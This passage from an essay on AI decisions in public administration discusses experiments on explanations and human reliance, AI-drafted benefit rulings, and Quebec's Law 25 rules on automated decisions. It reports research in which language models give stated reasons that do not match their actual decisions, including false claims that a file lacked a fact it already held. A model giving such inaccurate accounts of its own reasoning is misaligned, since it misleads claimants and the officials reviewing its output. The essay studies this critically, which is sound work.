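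Other recent experiments differ on whether explanations help people catch an AI's errors. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), explanations raised acceptance of correct advice from 69.9 to 74.6 percent, but people overrode wrong advice about equally often with explanations (37.7 percent) and without them (40.0 percent). In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), which used questions from the American law school admission test, explanations written by a language model gave the best results of four kinds of support, but even with them people recovered from only 47.5 percent of the AI's errors.

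The bet therefore looks poor for a lone reviewer with a one-sided explanation, but it may be better in an appeal. A claimant who posted her form knows whether the stated fact is true, which Palod and colleagues deliberately kept from their participants. Their most successful condition, with a case for and a case against, is also the one most like a hearing.

### Reasons written by language models

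When Maclure wrote in 2021, the worry was that an opaque system would give no reasons in ordinary language, but language models now produce such reasons in seconds. *Reason-Giving Without Reasoners?* (Pasquale 2025) discusses a plan by Nevada's employment department to have a Google AI service draft rulings on disputed unemployment benefits. The department hoped to cut the time per ruling from three hours to five minutes. The system would read the hearing transcript and the evidence and recommend a result with its own analysis, and a human referee would sign or revise the draft.

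Slosser and Olsen (2025), in *Why AI's lack of motivation doesn't preclude legal explainability*, argue that it doesn't matter whether the analysis had anything to do with the recommendation. They are answering Sarid and Ben-Zvi, who hold that administrative law requires officials to give the reasons they actually considered. Slosser and Olsen reply that the legal question is whether the institution's decision fits the legal rules, and that a clerk's private motives may have no bearing on this. If an AI states legal reasons as well as a person does, they argue, only the quality of those reasons counts.

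The critics' argument is persuasive for a single refusal. If the claimant's income is over the limit, the refusal is lawful, whoever wrote the letter. But the duty to give reasons also used to prevent some unjustified refusals, because an official who found no ground had to pay the claim. A language model told to defend a refusal will nearly always produce a plausible justification, and a referee with five minutes may not find the flaw in it.

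Pasquale thinks that legitimate reasons need a human reasoner, partly because machines lack felt experience. Slosser and Olsen could fairly ask how that affects the legal quality of a ruling. His argument from the duty to consider is better. In *Tickner v Chapman*, an Australian case about land sacred to Indigenous women, the judges held that a minister had to consider the submissions himself and could not rely on a summary. Someone who reads the arguments before deciding can still change her mind. Pasquale also repeats a warning that a Nevada court cannot substitute its own judgment for the referee's, so a claimant might be unable to overturn a fact that the AI invented. This is a problem for the comparison with appellate judges, who take the facts as the trial court found them.

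Another objection is that reasons unconnected to a decision do not explain it. Graff (2025) argues in *Explainable AI Does not Provide Reason Explanations* that methods for explaining black-box models do not reveal the model's reasons, and that presenting their results as reasons invites over-reliance. Researchers can partly test whether the reasons a language model gives are connected to its decisions.

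Rastogi (2026), in *Does a model's stated reason for rejecting a candidate do any work?*, gave small open models a factual question and short profiles of several possible answers, then asked what was missing from a profile they had ruled out. One model ruled out a film because its profile did not mention the director's death. When Rastogi added a sentence giving a date of death and asked again, the model switched to that film. Adding an irrelevant sentence of similar length as a control did not change the model's choice.

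The results of many such trials were mixed. In one set of three models, supplying the missing fact shifted the choice more than adding the irrelevant sentence did, but a second set did not clearly show this effect. About 32 percent of the specific complaints were false, because the profile already contained the supposedly missing fact. An office that sent letters like these would wrongly tell nearly a third of the claimants who received a specific complaint that they had failed to supply something already in their file.

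*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) reports more encouraging results. Researchers had a second model predict how a first would answer, with and without the first model's explanations. The explanations improved the predictions for every model tested, so they carry information about what the model will do, but even the best ones corrected only about a third of the mistaken predictions.

It is unclear whether larger models will close the gap. In *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026), models had to propose an edit to a text that would change their own answer, and each doubling in model size went with a 12-point rise in how often the edit worked. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* found no such steady gain above a modest level of capability. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) doubts that these explanations reflect genuine introspection, but it also cautions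 against drawing strong conclusions from the tests, because the same model can give different answers to the same input on different runs.

An office could use Rastogi's method to check its own letters without examining the model's internals. If a letter gives a missing form as the reason for a refusal, staff can add the form to the file, run the system several times and see whether it still recommends refusal. If it does, the missing form may still be a valid legal ground, and the refusal may stand. But a claimant who finds the form will get the same recommendation again, and the office should know that before it tells her the missing form was the problem.

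## Maclure's ethics work in Quebec and his case for binding law

An office can choose whether to test its letters in this way, unless a law requires it. Maclure has advised a government that can pass such laws. According to McGill University, he was president of Quebec's commission on ethics in science and technology (Commission de l'éthique en science et en technologie) from 2017 to 2024. He published his article on public reason during that time, and has since argued that ethical principles for AI need to be backed by binding law.

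### The commission's advice on AI

The Quebec government appoints the commission's 13 members, including its president. They advise the minister responsible for the economy and innovation on ethical questions in science and technology, and organize public debate about them. The minister can ignore the commission's opinions because they are not binding.

Under Maclure, the commission turned to AI at work. In April 2021 its members adopted *Les effets de l'intelligence artificielle sur le monde du travail*, an opinion on automation, insecure jobs and inequality written by Rocheleau-Houle (2021). A follow-up opinion, which McGill University announced in January 2024, dealt with algorithmic management, the use of software to direct, monitor and assess workers. An employee who loses shifts because of such software is in much the same position as the benefits claimant.

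The commission addressed notice, explanation and recourse for automated decisions in general in May 2020, when Quebec's privacy regulator was consulting on proposed rules for AI. *Réponse au document de consultation sur l'intelligence artificielle*, by Torrès-Parent (2020), one of the commission's ethics advisers, sets out its answers. The regulator had proposed letting people demand an explanation of the main factors behind an automated decision and of the logic of the system that made it. The commission distinguished between explaining how a system works and explaining the reasons for its result, and thought the reasons mattered more. Even if an organization fully disclosed its system's logic, people would still have to ask whether the decision was legitimate.

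This is close to how Maclure pairs explanation with justification, and he probably influenced it. On this point, Torrès-Parent cites a 2018 survey of AI ethics that Maclure co-wrote.

The commission also recognized that some discriminatory patterns show up only in data covering everyone, so telling one person which facts were used in their case can't reveal them. It suggested allowing collective legal action so that people would not each have to uncover and contest such patterns alone.

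Contesting a decision also happens only after the harm, so the commission was interested in a "right to reasonable inferences", an idea from the legal scholars Sandra Wachter and Brent Mittelstadt. Before drawing conclusions about people from their data, an organization would have to show that the data were appropriate, that the conclusions were relevant and morally acceptable, and that its methods were reliable. The commission added that organizations should have to give this justification even when a system can find patterns that humans cannot grasp. This right is the closest idea in the brief to Maclure's strong explainability requirement, because the organization would need to have its reasons ready before it acts.

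The commission supported a right to have a human review an automated decision. It suggested that the review could include finding out why the system had gone wrong and correcting it, so that the next person did not suffer the same error. It also raised the possibility of extending the right to very small businesses flagged by a fraud-detection algorithm.

It was more cautious on other proposals. It doubted that hospitals could always warn patients in advance about automated inferences. It also feared abuse if people could have an inference about themselves changed without first showing some harm or going through a review. It agreed that regulators should have access to the code of algorithms, though with a neural network this would be of little use unless they could also run it.

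Maclure's other public role in this period was in a consultation on regulating AI by the Conseil de l'innovation du Québec, the province's innovation council. He took part as president of the ethics commission. The council's *Les autres impacts sociétaux de l'intelligence artificielle* (2024) names him as one of three leaders of the group on democracy, the environment and culture. Another was Lyse Langlois, the head of OBVIA, an observatory that studies the effects of AI and digital technology on society. Maclure's documented connection with OBVIA itself consists of two talks that McGill University lists, one on major risks from AI and one on AI-assisted creative work.

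One of the group's recommendations was that the government give researchers as much data from ministries and public bodies as privacy rules allow. Outsiders could then check for hidden patterns in whom a network singles out for scrutiny. The council published its final report, *Prêt pour l'IA*, in January 2024.

### Quebec's rules on automated decisions

By then Quebec had binding rules. Its legislature passed a privacy reform known as Law 25 in September 2021, and the part on automated decisions took effect two years later. Section 65.2 of the province's access-to-information act contains the rules for public bodies, and a parallel section of the private-sector privacy act puts the same duties on businesses.

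The dates suggest that Maclure was not responsible for this. The bill already contained the section when the government introduced it in June 2020, before his article appeared. The commission's brief was only a month old then, and it commented on proposals that the privacy regulator had written.

The table compares his proposed duty with the rule for public bodies.

| Element | Maclure's proposed duty | Section 65.2 |
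|---|---|---|
| Decisions covered | Automated decisions affecting wellbeing, rights and opportunities | Any decision based exclusively on automated processing of personal information |
| When the duty applies | Before the organization uses the system | Once there is a decision about someone |
| Notice | Not a separate element, though reasons must be publicly available | At the latest, when the body announces the decision |
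| Explanation | The organization must show that it can explain its decisions | On request: the personal information used, the reasons, and the principal factors and parameters |
| Justification | Reasons must be acceptable as well as available | No express test |
| A chance to be heard | Left to institutions, such as review and appeal | The person may put observations to an employee able to review the decision |
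| A human formally decides | Human review is one way to meet the duty | The section does not apply |

The Quebec rule is broader than Maclure's in one respect. It has no threshold of importance, so legislators did not have to settle which decisions affect someone's wellbeing enough for the rule to apply.

Suppose the invented benefits office lets its neural network refuse the claimant without involving an official. The office must tell her that the decision was fully automated. If she asks, it must tell her what personal information it used and the reasons and main factors behind the refusal. It must also tell her that she can have errors in that information corrected, and let her present her case to an employee who could change the result. If the office lost her form, these steps may well be enough to get her the money.

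The regulator originally proposed giving her a right to an account of the system's logic. The section gives her a right to "reasons" instead, which is arguably better for her, given what the commission said about logic and legitimacy. The regulator also proposed a right to a review by a human being. The section instead lets her submit observations to someone in a position to carry out a review, which is a weaker right if that person is free to read them and do nothing.

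It is unclear what counts as reasons here. The section lists reasons as well as factors and parameters, which suggests that a ranking of inputs is not enough. On that reading, the office could not just run LIME on her file and report that the missed forms were the main factor. An office that does not know why its network refuses people could not answer her lawfully, and it should have discovered that problem before it started using the network. The Quebec rule may therefore imply a fair part of Maclure's duty for fully automated decisions without stating it.

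However, no one has to check the grounds for a decision until a claimant asks. Public bodies must assess the privacy risks of a new information system in advance, but an office with secure data could pass that assessment even if it had no defensible ground for refusing anyone. And if the office told a claimant that changes of address count against her, section 65.2 would not require it to show that they should.

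The word "exclusively" leaves a bigger gap. If an official clicks "confirm" on each of the network's recommendations, several hundred a day, then on a literal reading the decisions no longer rest exclusively on automated processing. The office would not have to tell the claimant that a network was involved or what it relied on. A regulator or court might decide that the confirmations are a sham and apply the section anyway, but the claimant could not complain without knowing about the network.

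She would still have some protection, because Quebec's administrative justice act requires public authorities to give reasons for unfavourable decisions. A bank's customer has no such general right, so a nominal human decision-maker could remove most of the protection Law 25 gives that customer. The rule also gives organizations an incentive to appoint one. Maclure's proposal handles this case better, at least in principle, because an organization that relies on human review to meet its duty has to show that the reviewers can explain and justify the decisions they sign.

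### Why voluntary codes were not enough

Maclure evidently thought Law 25 was not enough. On 27 September 2023, days after its rules on automated decisions took effect, he and Alexis Morin-Martel, a colleague at McGill, published "The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence Await the Law" in the magazine *Policy Options*. According to a McGill University notice, they wanted Quebec to take the lead and adopt its own legislation on the principles that should govern AI.

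Two years later, Maclure and Morin-Martel (2025) set out the theory behind this in *AI Ethics' Institutional Turn*. The paper starts from the "staggering number" of non-binding ethical codes for AI that companies, governments and other organizations have adopted, apparently without much improvement in how AI organizations behave. Maclure had himself served on the scientific committee for one such code, the Montreal Declaration, a set of voluntary principles for developing AI responsibly, according to a biographical note from Canada's Federation for the Humanities and Social Sciences.

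Maclure and Morin-Martel would give priority in AI ethics to the design of institutions, meaning how an organization makes its decisions. They reject some critics' conclusion that AI ethics can only be ethics washing, the use of ethical language to look responsible without changing anything. They also reject the more hopeful view that the main task is to teach engineers and managers good principles. They argue that institutional design needs binding law for two reasons.

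One argument for binding law concerns motivation. An engineer at the benefits office might discover that the network penalizes people for moving house. She has read the office's code of ethics and takes it seriously. Her manager has read it too, but retraining the network would delay the project by six months, and the code sets no penalty for carrying on. Better ethics training would not help her much, since she already knows what is wrong, but a law would let her tell the manager that the office could face a complaint or a fine.

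The other reason for binding law is that it helps settle what words like "transparency" or "fairness" require. Maclure and Morin-Martel call this the "semantic determination" of high-level principles. An office that promises transparency in its code could claim to keep the promise by publishing a web page about its use of AI, or by printing the network's weights. Section 65.2 is much harder to satisfy this way because it specifies what the office must tell the claimant, and when.

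Still, a statute can leave the required explanation vague. In 2020 the ethics commission had already said that phrases such as the "most important parameters" of a decision needed defining, and Torrès-Parent mentioned suggestions for specifying what organizations must disclose, such as the weight given to each characteristic. The legislature kept a similarly general phrase. Compared with a voluntary code, a law mostly adds a procedure for resolving this vagueness. When a claimant complains that her letter explained too little, a regulator or judge has to rule on the complaint, and the next office can read the ruling.

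The case for binding law fits Maclure's older argument about atomistic bias. He had said that an official's sincerity matters less than the procedures that test her reasons, and he and Morin-Martel treat the good intentions of people in AI organizations in much the same way. Bodies like the ethics commission still have a sensible role, even though their opinions are as non-binding as any code, because the commission advises a government that can legislate. Maclure and Morin-Martel think ethics can contribute to "legislative innovation".

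The weakest part of the case is probably the claim that the codes failed. Maclure and Morin-Martel say only that the codes "seemingly" failed, and it is hard to know how the same organizations would have behaved without them. Even if the codes did fail, it doesn't follow that a general AI law would do better than enforcing existing law or writing narrower rules for lending, hiring and benefits.

Witnesses before a Canadian parliamentary committee have recently made both points. In November 2025, one said that a wide range of law already applied to AI, citing Quebec's transparency rules for automated decisions (House of Commons of Canada, 2025). This witness argued that Parliament should look for gaps before imposing new requirements, because in law "slow and steady often proves the wiser approach". A few days later, the lawyer Carole Piovesan praised Singapore's voluntary framework, which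 she considered relatively effective at building trust (House of Commons of Canada, *Témoignages*, 2025). She also wanted a sector-by-sector review of where existing law falls short.

Singapore is a fair counterexample to the idea that voluntary rules achieve nothing. But trust is an odd measure of success, since people can trust an office that refuses them for bad reasons, and may trust it more if they never learn those reasons. The advice to look for gaps is harder to dismiss, and Maclure could accept it. In Quebec, one gap that is easy to find concerns the official who confirms several hundred recommendations a day.

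Maclure returned to the philosophical question in a seminar at Pompeu Fabra University in Barcelona on 26 November 2025. McGill University announced it as "AI, Public Reason and the Right to Explanation". His 2021 proposal placed a duty on organizations, whereas a right would belong to the claimant, who could invoke it herself if an organization failed in that duty.
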